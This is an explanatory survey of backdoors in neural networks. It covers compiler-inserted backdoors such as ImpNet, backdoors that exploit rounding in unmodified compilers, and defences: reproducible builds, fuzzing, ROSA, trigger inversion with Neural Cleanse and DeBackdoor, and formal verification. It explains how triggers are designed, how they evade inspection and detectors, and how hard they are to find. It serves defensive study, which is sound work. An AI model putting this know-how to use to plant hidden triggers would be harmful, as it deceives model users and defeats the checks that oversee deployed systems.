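Before a model runs on a phone or a server, a compiler usually translates it into fast machine code. Inspecting the exported ONNX file cannot reveal what the compiler adds later. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated an attack that inserts a backdoor at this stage, using a modified copy of TVM, a widely used compiler for neural networks.

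TVM compiles a model through several intermediate representations. The graph representation describes the model's operators, much like ONNX. The operator representation breaks them down into loops and memory accesses, and a backend representation adapts these to a particular kind of chip before TVM generates machine code. ImpNet adds its trigger detector and payload to the graph representation, just before TVM breaks it down, so the training data, the model's source code, the weights and the exported file are all clean.

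Clifford and colleagues consider three ways a victim might end up with such a model. The victim may download a model that somebody else has already compiled, or install a compiler without checking it against its source code. An attacker could also contribute a new optimisation or support for a new chip to a legitimate compiler and hide the malicious code in that contribution.

ImpNet's trigger is a pattern of repetition. In text, it can be the distances between successive uses of the word "and". With seven uses and distances of up to nine tokens, there are 9⁷ possible patterns, about 4.8 million, and the researchers found no match for theirs in all of Wikipedia. In images, the trigger is a 10×10-pixel patch in which each pixel's three colour values either equal a base value or differ from it by a single brightness step. This gives 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, far too many to try. ImpNet reached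 a 100% attack success rate in both images and text without reducing accuracy on clean inputs.

The huge number of possible patterns hides the trigger only from someone who tests the model by running it. A person who can read the modified graph sees a branch from the input to the output, whatever pattern it detects. The branch is much harder to find in machine code. Clifford and colleagues examined a compiled language model with Ghidra, a tool that reconstructs readable code from machine code. The program had several tens of thousands of lines, and its top level looked the same as a clean version's. One function made three additional calls, which added about 600 lines to its 12,000.

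The names of the three functions referred to a sliding window and equality tests, which might help an investigator. But an attacker who distributes the compiled model can remove the names, and 114 other functions already had no meaningful names in Ghidra. Clifford and colleagues conclude that finding ImpNet in compiled code is intractable in general, though possible for someone who knows exactly what to look for.

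They also planned a version that would be harder to analyse. A second thread would overwrite the model's output slightly later if the trigger was present, making the attack depend on timing. This didn't work in TVM, which at the time turned the necessary parallel loops into serial ones.

### Backdoors from an unmodified compiler

Chen and colleagues showed that an attacker can also exploit a compiler that is not malicious. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of operations can change the answer. If a computer keeps three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because it rounds 1004 down to 1000 after each addition. But 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010, because it rounds 1008 up. Compilers reorder and merge operations to save time, which slightly changes the results.

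The researchers first measured these changes in clean models. They compiled three image classifiers with the PyTorch compiler, TVM and ONNX Runtime, for a processor and a graphics card, and compared the outputs of the original and compiled models on 100 random test images in each case. Compilation always changed the scores, typically by less than a millionth, but never the chosen class. The paper distinguishes three standards of equivalence. If M is the original model and C the compiled one, *semantic equivalence* requires M(x) = C(x) for every input x. *Decision equivalence* requires only that both choose the same class for every x. *Observable decision equivalence* requires the same class only for a finite set of tested inputs. The compilers met only this last standard in the experiment.

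The attack exploits inputs that were not tested. Suppose that, for an image with the trigger, a value early in the network is 0.4999999 in the original model and 0.5000001 in the compiled one. The attacker sets a threshold of 0.5 for this value, so that a neuron is active only in the compiled model. They then train the later layers to choose the target class when this neuron is active and the correct class otherwise.

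The tests covered six image models, the same three compilers and both kinds of hardware. In the original models, the trigger worked about as often as chance. After compilation, the attack success rate was between 96.6% and 100%, although the figure in the abstract is 100%. The original and compiled models agreed on at least 99.9% of clean images. Four existing backdoor detectors gave the original models scores similar to clean models.

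The learned weights carry this backdoor, so it is not architectural in the strict sense. Retraining from scratch would remove it, and even fine-tuning reduced its success rate from 100% to 24% and 18% on two ten-class models, where chance is 10%. The attacker adds no operators to the graph. The threshold is an ordinary bias in front of an ordinary activation, so a path search finds nothing, and a diff of the compiled graph shows only the usual optimisations. The malicious behaviour first appears when somebody runs the compiled model on a triggered input.

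Chen and colleagues also compiled the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a large public repository, and searched for inputs on which compilation changed the answer. In 31 of the models they found "natural triggers", patterns that changed the answer in at least 80% of trials when the rest of the image was filled with random values. This doesn't mean that anyone had tampered with those models. The search began by adjusting images until the two highest scores were almost equal, so a tiny rounding difference could decide between them. Chen and colleagues note that the patterns were also rather large.

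### Checking the build

The most direct defense against ImpNet is to extend graph inspection into the compiler. The defender saves the graph before and after each stage and compares the versions. ImpNet's branch would appear as operators that are in the graph TVM breaks down into loops but not in the graph that entered TVM. But a malicious compiler could save a clean graph for inspection and compile a different one. To prevent this, the defender can run the stages as separate programs and give the next stage exactly the file they inspected. They must still trust that stage and know which rewrites are legitimate.

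Clifford and colleagues consider a related idea, compiling each layer separately so that the compiler never handles both the input and the output of the whole model. An attacker could still pass the trigger along by copying it into an unimportant part of each layer's output. Using a different compiler for each layer would make this harder, but they advise against it because every additional compiler is another possible target and a compromised first layer could do enough damage on its own.

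Reproducible builds expose a compiler binary that doesn't match its published source. A build is reproducible if the same source code, tools and settings always produce the same file, bit for bit. Independent parties can then build the compiler, or compile the model, and compare their results. This requires fixing the build choices, which takes some work with compilers that time several versions of an operator and keep the fastest.

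Reproducible builds don't help if the malicious code is in the published source, because everyone then builds the same backdoor. Somebody has to review that source line by line. Clifford and colleagues expect automatic code analysers to miss ImpNet because it contains none of the programming errors these tools are designed to detect, such as memory overflows. A digital signature shows who released a file, but the signer may have unknowingly used a compromised compiler.

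A defender who compiles the model with two independent toolchains is assuming that the same attacker has not compromised both. The two programs will differ in their machine code, so the defender has to compare their outputs. An ImpNet model and a clean one give the same answers on ordinary test inputs, so agreement on those inputs is almost no evidence about whether there is a backdoor. The comparison is more useful if both versions keep running after deployment, which takes about twice the computation. When the attacker uses the trigger, the answers differ and the system can raise an alarm.

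With unmodified compilers, whether comparing two compiled versions of a model reveals a backdoor depends heavily on the attacker's choice of target. Chen and colleagues made one model whose trigger worked 99.8% of the time with the PyTorch compiler on a graphics card, but only at chance level in the five other combinations of compiler and hardware. Comparison with a version from a second compiler would have revealed the backdoor as soon as someone used the trigger. Another of their models was backdoored in every combination they tried, so two compiled versions could agree on the attacker's answer, and the defender would have to run the uncompiled model as well.

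Equivalence checking tries to prove that two versions of a model compute the same function on every input. In the toy example, the clean and suspect models' scores for class t differ by M · g(x), so they are equal only where the detector's output g(x) is 0. A solver that looks for a counterexample could return an image with a white corner, which would show the defender the trigger without any need to guess it. *ShadowLogic* lists such proofs, for graphs before and after export, as a goal for future work. Such a proof only compares a model with its reference, so it does not rule out a backdoor that is already in the reference.

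For real compilers, the proof needs an exact mathematical description of every operator and optimisation. Chen and colleagues discuss an existing tool that automatically checks the steps of one family of machine-learning compilers. It covers a limited number of well-known optimisations and looks for logical errors, not rounding differences. Clifford and colleagues add that even a correct optimisation can break a security guarantee in the original program.

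Rounding also prevents even non-malicious compilers from achieving exact equality, so the checker has to allow a small difference. The result depends on where it allows this difference. If it allows a millionth at every operator, it can accept each step in the compilation of Chen and colleagues' backdoored model, since each is a legitimate optimisation. It would have to limit the difference in the final scores, for all inputs, to detect that the compiled model chooses another class when the trigger is present.

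## Fuzzing and trigger search: looking for hidden behaviour by running the model

A defender can run a model even if its graph is missing or too complex to read, and running it also tests whatever a compiler has added. But a backdoored model behaves normally on almost every input, so the defender has to find one of the rare inputs that trigger the backdoor and then notice that the output is wrong.

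### The fuzzing loop

Fuzzing started as a way to crash ordinary programs by feeding them random data. A modern fuzzer begins with a few valid inputs, called seeds. It repeatedly picks a seed, changes it slightly at random (a mutation), runs the program on the result and records which code ran. If the new input reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer keeps it as a seed. After every run, the fuzzer also applies a rule, called an oracle, to check whether the program's behaviour was suspicious.

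Keeping useful inputs lets the fuzzer solve a hard problem in stages. Suppose hidden code runs only if four input bytes have the right values. Each byte has 256 possible values, so there are about 4.3 billion combinations. If the fuzzer can test the bytes one at a time and see when each is right, it needs at most 1,024 attempts. Fuzzers for ordinary software can now split comparisons this way, which is one reason Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues (2025), in *ROSA*, consider them credible tools for finding backdoors.

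These fuzzers measure their progress by code coverage, which records the branches of the program that have run so far. Code coverage gives little information about a neural network, because nearly every operator runs on every input. A single image runs all six operators of the toy gate, even if the gate's result is zero.

Fuzzers for neural networks track activations, the numbers that the operators produce. The simplest measure, neuron coverage, counts the neurons whose activation has exceeded a threshold for at least one test input. Finer measures divide each neuron's usual range into intervals and count the intervals that the tests have reached. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) describes DeepHunter, a fuzzer that uses both kinds of measure and can handle models for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

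*TensorFuzz* (2018), by Odena and Goodfellow, describes a tool that stores the activations from earlier runs and keeps a new input only if its activations are far from the nearest stored ones. According to *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), the tool outperformed random search in three tests. It found inputs that made a numerically unstable model output "not a number", inputs on which a 32-bit model and its 16-bit copy disagreed, and unwanted behaviour in a language model that writes one character at a time. The second test resembles searching for differences between original and compiled models, but none of the three involved a backdoor.

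A fuzzer's chance of finding a backdoor depends heavily on which activations it measures. The toy gate adds up the brightness of nine corner pixels to get a number s, and raises the score of class t if s is above 8.5. Neuron coverage records only whether the gate's ReLU, one neuron among thousands, is active, so s = 8.4 counts no more than s = 4. If the fuzzer instead divides the range of s − 8.5 into intervals, reaching an interval closer to the threshold counts as progress. A defender who has found a suspicious branch by static graph inspection can set the fuzzer to measure only that branch.

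### The cost of finding the toy gate

Suppose first that the fuzzer gives every pixel a random brightness between 0 and 1. The gate fires only if the nine corner pixels together fall short of pure white by less than 0.5. The probability of this is

P(s > 8.5) = 0.5⁹ / 9! ≈ 5.4 × 10⁻⁹

or about 5.4 in a billion, so the fuzzer needs 186 million images on average. On a machine that processes 10,000 small images a second, this takes about five hours. If the attacker uses two such gates on separate groups of pixels and requires both to fire, the probability is squared and the same machine needs more than 100,000 years.

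Restricting the pixels to black and white greatly reduces the number of images the search must try. The gate then fires only if all nine pixels are white, which happens once in 2⁹ = 512 images. Two gates that must fire together depend on 18 pixels, so a blind search takes 2¹⁸ = 262,144 images on average. But if the fuzzer can monitor each gate separately, it can find an input that fires the first gate, keep those nine pixels and search for the second, which takes about 512 + 512 attempts. With three gates, the blind search takes 134 million images and the staged search about 1,500.

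| Search | Images needed |
|---|---|
| One gate, random brightness | about 186 million on average |
| One gate, random black and white pixels | 512 on average |
| Two gates, black and white pixels, blind | 262,144 on average |
| Two gates, black and white pixels, each gate visible | about 1,000 on average |
| One gate, white-box climb on a 32×32 image | about 1,000 at most |

The last row describes a white-box fuzzer, which can read values inside the graph. A black-box fuzzer can read only the outputs, which the gate does not affect below the threshold, so it cannot measure how close an input is to triggering the gate. The white-box fuzzer can read s − 8.5, which is about −4 for a random image. It can brighten one pixel at a time and keep each change that raises this value. After going through all 1,024 pixels of a 32×32 image, it has turned the whole corner white.

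If the fuzzer can also calculate gradients, the search takes even less work. A gradient measures how much a value changes when each input increases slightly. The gradient of s − 8.5 is 1 for the nine corner pixels and 0 for all others, so a single calculation identifies every pixel that affects s. The gradient of the final class score doesn't reveal these pixels, because the ReLU is flat below the threshold.

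This kind of hill climbing needs a value that improves gradually as the input gets closer to the trigger. An attacker can remove that signal by using a cryptographic check, which fails in the same way whether an input is nearly right or completely wrong.

Random pixels also don't resemble real photographs well. For example, a product photograph with a white background would activate the toy gate. A sensible fuzzing campaign therefore starts from varied real images and includes mutations that an attacker could easily make, such as adding plain squares, stickers, borders and text.

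### Choosing an oracle

A fuzzer that reaches the trigger still needs an oracle that can detect the resulting misbehaviour. The most obvious rule is to report label flips, in which a mutation that should make no difference changes the model's answer, such as a white corner that changes "cat" to "lorry", but clean models make these mistakes too. In the tests by Bober-Irizar and colleagues, the checkerboard reduced even the clean model's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. One flip is therefore weak evidence. The defender has a much better reason to investigate if the same small change makes the model put many different images in the same class.

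Other oracles check the model's confidence. Classifiers usually convert their scores into probabilities, and Childress and colleagues describe fuzzing that looks for sudden shifts in these probabilities or in their entropy. Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the classes. Two of the payloads described earlier move it in opposite directions. When the toy gate adds 500 to one score, that class gets a probability of practically 100%, and the entropy falls almost to zero. The multiplicative payload of Langford and colleagues sets all scores to zero, so each of ten classes gets 10% and the entropy reaches its maximum. An oracle that reports only unusually high entropy would miss the toy gate. Childress and colleagues warn that both kinds of rule can miss a trigger that changes the outputs only slightly.

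A metamorphic oracle checks a relation that should hold between two runs, so the defender doesn't have to know the right answer to either. For example, servers often process inputs from several users in one batch, and each user's output should not depend on the other inputs. The defender can test this by running one input in two different batches and comparing its outputs. Childress and colleagues discuss backdoors that leak or change the results of other users in the same batch. A fuzzer that runs every image alone could never expose these backdoors.

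Changing the batch size can affect this check's results, because it can change the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. The defender can keep the batch size and the input's position in the batch fixed, and ignore very small differences. The check misses the toy gate, which affects only the image that contains the trigger, so the check has to run alongside other oracles. No published experiment appears to use it to fuzz models for backdoors.

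### ROSA: fuzzing ordinary software for backdoors

The most thorough evaluation of fuzzing as a way to find backdoors covers conventional programs. Kokkonis and colleagues built ROSA to find backdoors such as a secret password in the source code of a login tool. Ordinary fuzzers mainly look for crashes, which a well-made backdoor does not cause. ROSA adds a metamorphic oracle to the existing fuzzer AFL++. The oracle checks whether inputs of the same family, such as two wrong passwords, have similar effects on the computer, as they should.

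ROSA first fuzzes the program for one minute and stores inputs that take different routes through the code, as examples of normal behaviour. It then fuzzes for hours. For each new input, it finds the stored input that took the most similar route and compares the types of system call (requests to the operating system) that the program made in each run. If the new input, such as a wrong password, leads to a type of call that the program did not make for the stored input, ROSA reports it.

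If the first phase is too short, ROSA has few examples and reports harmless inputs, but if it is too long, the fuzzer may trigger the backdoor and store it as normal behaviour. This happened in about 6% of the runs, but it never stopped ROSA from finding the backdoor later.

Kokkonis and colleagues tested ROSA on 17 backdoors. Seven were authentic, including four from router software, and ten were synthetic, most of them planted in well-known open-source programs by a researcher who had not helped develop ROSA. They ran ROSA ten times for eight hours on each backdoor, plus ten extra runs on one router with different seeds. ROSA found the backdoor in 156 of the 180 runs (87%), after an hour and a half on average. An expert had to check about seven suspicious inputs per run, at roughly two minutes each. Stringer, an older tool that searches programs for suspicious text without running them,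 was almost 2,000 times faster but found only four of the 17 backdoors and left an average of 308 pieces of text to check.

All 24 failures occurred because the fuzzer never generated an input that triggered the backdoor. Whenever an input did trigger the backdoor, the oracle recognised it. With standard seeds, ROSA never found the backdoor in the Belkin router. In ten extra runs with seeds aimed at the part of the program that reads web addresses, it succeeded seven times. The claim that ROSA finds all 17 backdoors depends on those specialised seeds. The evaluation also excluded the well-known backdoor in the xz compression tool, because its trigger requires a cryptographic signature that no fuzzer could guess in reasonable time.

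ROSA has not been tested on neural networks, and neither of its measurements transfers directly, because a classifier follows the same route through its operators for every image and a wrong class score involves no unusual system call. A version for models could match each new image with the stored image whose activations in the ordinary layers are most similar, then compare their class scores. This should suit the toy gate, because darkening a white corner slightly barely affects the ordinary layers but can lower the score of class t by 500. It would be much less suitable for a backdoor that makes the later layers produce the activations typical of the target class, because the closest match might then be a genuine image of that class, with the same output.

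It is also uncertain whether the finding that the search failed but the oracle worked applies to models. Backdoor behaviour is harder for an oracle to recognise in a classifier, because calling a cat a dog looks like an ordinary mistake, whereas a program that opens a command line with full privileges behaves very differently from one that rejects a password.

### Trigger inversion

Fuzzing tries many inputs in the hope of hitting a trigger. Trigger inversion instead starts from the attacker's presumed goal and uses optimisation to search for one small change that makes the model give a chosen answer for almost any input. *Neural Cleanse*, a 2019 conference paper by Wang, Yao and colleagues, introduced the best-known version.

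They describe a trigger by a pattern Δ, which is an image, and a mask m, which determines how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. The altered image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

The pattern Δ replaces the original pixel where m is 1 and leaves it unchanged where m is 0. For each possible target class, the optimiser adjusts m and Δ so that the model assigns a set of clean images to that class, while keeping the mask as small as possible. If one class needs a much smaller mask than the others, Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor, along with its target class and the reconstructed trigger.

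If a nine-pixel trigger forces class t, changing nine pixels is enough to make the model classify any image as t, whereas a class without a backdoor should require larger changes. Comparing classes this way assumes that most classes have no backdoor, that the trigger is small and that it works on images of every class.

*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) drops some of these assumptions and is designed for models that the defender can only run. It needs a few clean images but no gradients, training data or other models for comparison. The defender supplies templates for broad kinds of trigger. The template for a patch, for example, allows any position, size, shape and pattern up to some limit. DeBackdoor then searches for a trigger by simulated annealing, starting with a random one and changing it slightly at each step. It keeps every improvement and sometimes accepts a worse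 trigger to avoid getting stuck early, but does so less often as the search continues.

The attack success rate itself would be a poor guide for this search, because it changes only when an image switches class. Popovic and colleagues therefore use a smooth substitute. For each image, let δ be the probability of the target class minus the highest probability of any other class. The image then contributes

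1 / (1 + e^(−λδ))

to an average over all the test images. With λ = 10, an image with δ = −0.2 contributes 0.12. If a small change to the trigger raises δ to −0.1, the contribution rises to 0.27, although the image is still in its original class and the success rate has not moved.

The paper's settings do not quite fit this formula. It reports the best results with λ = 0.6, but the difference between two probabilities is at most 1, so the score could not exceed 65%. The paper reports scores above 99%. The researchers may have scaled the values in a way that the formula omits.

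### Detection figures for backdoors in the weights

Popovic and colleagues evaluated DeBackdoor on 2,000 clean and backdoored models from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, and on two further sets of 1,700 models. They measured most results by AUROC, the probability that a random backdoored model gets a higher score than a random clean one. A value of 1 means the two groups separate completely, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the competition models, DeBackdoor reached 1 for every combination of trigger type and data set except patches on handwritten digits, where it reached 0.9. Some of those patches measured 10×10 pixels on a 28×28 image, large enough to make even a clean model classify one digit as another.

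The paper compares the detector with others by the share of backdoored models that each one found. The ranges below cover four image data sets, and most of the figures come from an earlier paper.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | DeBackdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, works on all classes | 75–100% | 100% |
| Faint overlay, works on all classes | 68–100% | 90–100% |
| Colour filter, works on all classes | 13–51% | 96–100% |
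| Patch, works on one class only | 0–23% | 88–100% |
| Faint overlay, works on one class only | 0–33% | 76–100% |
| Colour filter, works on one class only | 0–28% | 74–100% |

Neural Cleanse did well under the conditions its designers assumed and poorly elsewhere. A colour filter affects the whole image, so no small mask can reproduce it. If a trigger works only on pictures of one class, an optimiser that must convert pictures of every other class too will produce a large mask. Both detectors wrongly flagged up to about 5% of clean models in some settings, so a company that scans 1,000 clean models could face dozens of false alarms.

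DeBackdoor also reached an AUROC of 1 on two attacks whose triggers differ from image to image, WaNet, which slightly warps the picture, and LIRA, which adds nearly invisible noise. But AUROC measures how well the scores separate a group of backdoored models from a group of clean ones, whereas DeBackdoor's intended user has a single model and has to choose a threshold. Popovic and colleagues mention 95% as their standard threshold. In four of the six LIRA settings, the average score of the backdoored models was below that, in one case only 59%. Clean models in those settings scored 10% to 16%, so a lower threshold would have caught the backdoors, but the user would have to know in advance to lower it.

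A high score in a clean model can reflect a real weakness. Popovic and colleagues found that some classes are naturally easy to reach. In the models for handwritten digits, for example, a patch can often turn other digits into an 8. A successful search therefore doesn't show that somebody put the weakness there.

The search takes a minute or less per class on one graphics card, so a model with 1,000 classes could take most of a day unless the search runs on several cards. The tool's main limitation is that it can miss an attack that none of its templates describes, and Popovic and colleagues compare it to antivirus software in this respect.

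Other research on trigger inversion has run into the same difficulty. *BEAGLE* (2023) reports that methods that work on one attack may fail on another whose details the defender doesn't know. Several later methods search for changes in the model's internal features instead of the input's pixels, because pixel searches work poorly on triggers such as warping. According to *BAN* (2024), these methods may be unsuitable for backdoors with simple pixel triggers.

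Popovic and colleagues assume that a backdoor's trigger has a high success rate, and argue that an attacker cannot easily avoid this. Riaz and Yu (2026) dispute this in *Low-ASR Backdoors*, reporting that DeBackdoor, Neural Cleanse and two other defences miss backdoors whose triggers the attacker has deliberately made unreliable. Yu also co-wrote DeBackdoor.

### What is known about backdoors in the structure

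All the detection figures above concern backdoors in learned weights. None of the eight attacks used to test DeBackdoor changes the architecture, although its threat model allows the attacker to do so. Childress and colleagues recommend the tool for uncovering signs of architectural backdoors, but these experiments do not support that recommendation.

No published test seems to show a trigger inversion method reliably finding architectural backdoors. *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a structural attack that inserts a small extra module into existing models without retraining them, and reports that two leading detectors failed to find it. The module could contain a trigger for every class. This alone would defeat the comparison in Neural Cleanse, because no class would stand out if all had small triggers. *Neural Architectural Backdoors*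 (2022), which hides the backdoor in an automatically designed architecture, also claims robustness against defences.

There is also good reason to doubt that success with learned backdoors would carry over to architectural ones. Popovic and colleagues explain that a model trained to respond to one trigger often learns to respond to others that the attacker never intended. DeBackdoor detected the image-specific attacks by finding these by-products. The toy gate is built from fixed operators, which learn nothing, so it has no such by-products and gives no partial response to a partial trigger.

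If Neural Cleanse starts its search for the toy gate with a mask of 0.5 and a pattern of 0.5 everywhere, no pixel of the altered image can be brighter than 0.75, so s is at most 6.75 and the gate stays off. The gate then contributes nothing to the gradient, so the optimiser follows only the ordinary layers' gradient, towards patterns that resemble class t. It finds the gate only if those patterns happen to include a white corner. Otherwise, class t needs as large a mask as any other class and the model passes.

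DeBackdoor faces the same flat region, but a good template could still let it find the gate. Guessing the right kind of trigger helps the defender far more than using a better optimiser. If the nine pixels form a square, that square has only 900 possible positions in a 32×32 image, and trying a plain white square in each would certainly find the gate. Searching all the black and white patterns in every position would take 460,800 attempts for each test image.

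Some published structural backdoors should be easy to find this way, though this is inferred from their designs and not tested. HiddenLayer's image classifier outputs "tench" whenever any pixel is pure red. If pure red means within a tenth of the extreme value in each of the three colour channels, one random pixel in a thousand qualifies. A 224×224 image of random noise would contain about 50 such pixels, so the model would label almost every such image "tench". Two of HiddenLayer's other backdoors could be found without a search. A labelled test set with enough German shepherds would show that one model never recognises the breed, and labelled photographs of people with cups would show that the other fails to detect the people.

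ImpNet is at the other extreme. Its image trigger has far too many possible patterns to try, and an image that almost matches the trigger gets a normal output. A defender who knew how ImpNet's text trigger works and could test 100 texts a second would try all 4.8 million patterns in about 13 hours. A defender without that knowledge would have no reason to try this family of triggers before countless others.

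### Branches that never activate

Even when a search finds no trigger, a white-box fuzzer can list the parts of the graph that stayed inactive in every test. In a model with the toy gate, the list would include g, which was always zero. Childress and colleagues discuss a related defence, fine-pruning, which deletes neurons with little activity on clean data. They consider it poorly suited to architectural backdoors because the malicious logic may lie in an extra branch instead of the neurons, but a reviewer can still use the list to decide where to look.

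Harmless parts of a model can also stay inactive. During training, some ordinary ReLU neurons end up with weights that make them output zero for every realistic input. A padding mask has no effect if all the test texts have the same length, and an expert in a mixture-of-experts model may never run if the tests leave out the language it handles.

Conversely, a backdoor can look active. The payload of Langford and colleagues multiplies every score by 1 on clean inputs, so a tool that checks only for zeros would miss it. The tool should also check for values that never change. A faint detector would pass both checks because its output varies slightly on ordinary images.

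If a branch stays inactive for n randomly chosen inputs, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that it activates on fewer than about 3/n of inputs from the same source. For 10,000 photographs, this is 0.03%. The bound does not apply to inputs chosen by an attacker, because they are not random samples.

The defender can learn more by activating the branch artificially. Childress and colleagues describe Artificial Brain Stimulation, a method of changing the values of internal neurons and observing the effect on the output. Setting g to 0.5 in the toy model would make it classify almost every image as t, which is hard to reconcile with any legitimate purpose. But forcing an ordinary dead neuron to an extreme value can also change the output, so the defender still has to find out whether a real input could produce the inserted value.

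An owner who can't explain an inactive branch may prefer to remove it. Replacing g with zero leaves the output unchanged on every input tested so far, so the owner doesn't need to decide whether somebody planted the branch. But the branch may have been a safeguard for a rare case, such as a number too large for the format. The altered model would then fail on inputs that the tests had not covered.

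## Proving that a trigger cannot fire within a bounded set of inputs

Running a model cannot show that a suspicious branch will never activate, because the next input may be the one that triggers it. A proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once, but the defender has to state exactly which inputs and which behaviour it concerns. For the toy gate, whose output is g(x) = ReLU(s − 8.5), one such property is

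g(x) = 0 for every image x in a set S

If the trigger cannot fire on any image the model can receive, the owner can delete the branch without changing any output. A defender who hasn't found a suspicious branch can instead try to prove a property of the output, usually that the model chooses the same class for every image in a bounded set S.

### From one image to all images

The weakest useful claim is that no trigger exists near one clean image. S then contains every image that differs from the clean one by no more than a small limit. Childress and colleagues explain that this limit can apply to each pixel separately or to the overall (Euclidean) change across all pixels.

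Suppose the nine corner pixels of the clean image each have a brightness of 0.2, and S allows each pixel to change by at most 0.1. Each corner pixel is then at most 0.3, so their sum s is at most 2.7. This makes s − 8.5 at most −5.8, so the ReLU returns zero and the gate stays off for every image in S.

The same argument works for changes of up to 0.74 per pixel, or an overall change of up to 2.23. A white sticker exceeds both limits, because it changes each of the nine pixels by 0.8. Published proofs usually allow much smaller changes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes several image benchmarks that allow between 1/255 and 8/255 per pixel, or about 0.004 to 0.03. A proof limited to such small changes gives no protection against a visible sticker.

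A stronger claim is that no patch of a given size works as a trigger. The patch may have any colours and any position, but the same patch must make the model choose class t for almost every image. If the toy gate's nine pixels form a square, this claim is false for 3×3-pixel patches, because a white patch in the corner works.

The strongest claim is that no trigger exists. For the toy gate, this means that g(x) = 0 for every image with brightness values between 0 and 1. The upper bound on s is now 9, and an image with an all-white corner reaches it, which disproves the claim. For the output of a whole classifier, the claim has no clear meaning until the defender defines a trigger, because a useful classifier has to give different answers to different images.

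### Exact solvers

Childress and colleagues name two exact verifiers, Reluplex (Katz and colleagues, 2017) and its successor Marabou. Both search for a counterexample by splitting the problem into cases. Each ReLU outputs either zero or its input. Once the solver has chosen a case for every ReLU, only additions and multiplications by constants remain. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can then determine whether any input in S fits the chosen cases and violates the property.

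For the toy gate, a violation requires g to be above zero, so s must be above 8.5. If S limits the corner pixels to at most 0.3, no input in S meets this condition, and the solver proves that the gate stays off. If S contains all images, the solver returns a counterexample, such as an image whose nine corner pixels are white.

A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. Solvers avoid checking most of them. For example, they don't need to split a ReLU whose input is negative for every image in S, and Reluplex postpones other splits until it needs them. In the worst case, the number of combinations they must check still grows exponentially with n.

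This is to be expected, because the exact problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The reason is that a ReLU network can represent any 3-SAT problem, a logic puzzle that is itself NP-complete. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, this clause fails only if a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. The expression

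ReLU(c − a − b)

is 1 in that case and 0 in the seven others. Adding up one such ReLU for each clause gives the number of failed clauses. The network also has to exclude fractions, since its inputs can take any value between 0 and 1. For this it can use a second output, which adds up

ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − 0.5)

over all the variables. This expression is zero only when x is 0 or 1. An input that makes both outputs zero therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

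The 2026 competition included 100 networks that encode such puzzles, with up to 100 variables each. The networks use one ReLU for each clause and two for each variable. The benchmark's designer knew in advance which puzzles had solutions, so the organisers could use the networks to catch verifiers that gave wrong answers.

An attacker could exploit this difficulty by building a hard logic problem into the trigger detector, because the NAND gates of Langford and colleagues can compute any logical function. But NP-completeness describes the worst case, and a solver needs almost no time to check a detector as simple as the toy gate.

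### Bounds, false alarms and splitting

Bound-propagation verifiers calculate ranges of values instead of examining every combination of cases. The simplest version is interval bound propagation, which gave the toy gate's limit of 2.7 above. The calculated range contains every value that can occur, but it may also include values that can't. If the range rules out a violation, the verifier has proved the property. Otherwise, a violation may or may not be possible.

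Take one input x between 0 and 1 and the branch

h(x) = ReLU(x − 0.5) · ReLU(0.5 − x)

One of the two factors is always zero, so h is always zero and the branch is harmless. But each factor ranges from 0 to 0.5, so simple interval bounds allow a product of up to 0.25. The false alarm occurs because the calculation ignores that both factors depend on the same x.

The verifier can remove this false alarm by splitting the range of x at 0.5. The first factor is zero on the lower half and the second is zero on the upper half, so h is zero on both. In this method, called branch and bound, the verifier splits an input range or separates a ReLU's two cases, recalculates the bounds, and continues only with the parts it has not yet settled. It can give exact answers for ReLU networks with enough splits, but the number needed can again grow exponentially.

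Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits. Methods such as DeepPoly and CROWN give each value linear upper and lower bounds that depend on earlier values, so some terms can cancel. For example, if the input z of a ReLU lies between −0.5 and 0.5, its output is never above 0.5z + 0.25. If a branch added the two ReLUs in h instead of multiplying them, the true maximum would be 0.5, but simple intervals would allow 1. The linear upper bounds of the two ReLUs are 0.5x and 0.5 − 0.5x, and their sum is exactly 0.5 because x cancels.

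α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It tightens the bounds by adjusting their slopes, and it runs these calculations on a graphics card.

Bound propagation also works where trigger inversion has no gradient to follow, as with the toy gate. A verifier calculates the gate's range over the whole input set, so it finds that g could reach 0.5.

### Pham and Sun's patch verifier

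In *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, Pham and Sun (2022) presented what they call the first approach to formally verify that a network is safe from backdoor attacks. The user chooses a patch size, a target class and a success rate, such as 90%. The verifier tries to show that no patch of that size, at any fixed position, makes the network choose the target class for at least that share of the test images.

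The verifier begins with a small group of images. For each possible position of the patch (676 for a 3×3 patch on a 28×28 image), it treats the pixels under the patch as unknown numbers between 0 and 1 and leaves the rest of each image unchanged. DeepPoly then gives linear conditions that the patch must meet to fool the network on each image. The same patch has to fool the whole group, so the verifier combines these conditions. If they contradict each other at every position, no patch can fool all the images in the group.

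A realistic trigger fails on some images, so Pham and Sun add a statistical test. A patch that fools 90% of images fools all of five randomly chosen ones with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If such a patch exists, at most about 41% of random groups of five can be safe, meaning that no single patch fools all five images. The verifier keeps drawing random groups until there is strong evidence that the share of safe groups is above or below this limit.

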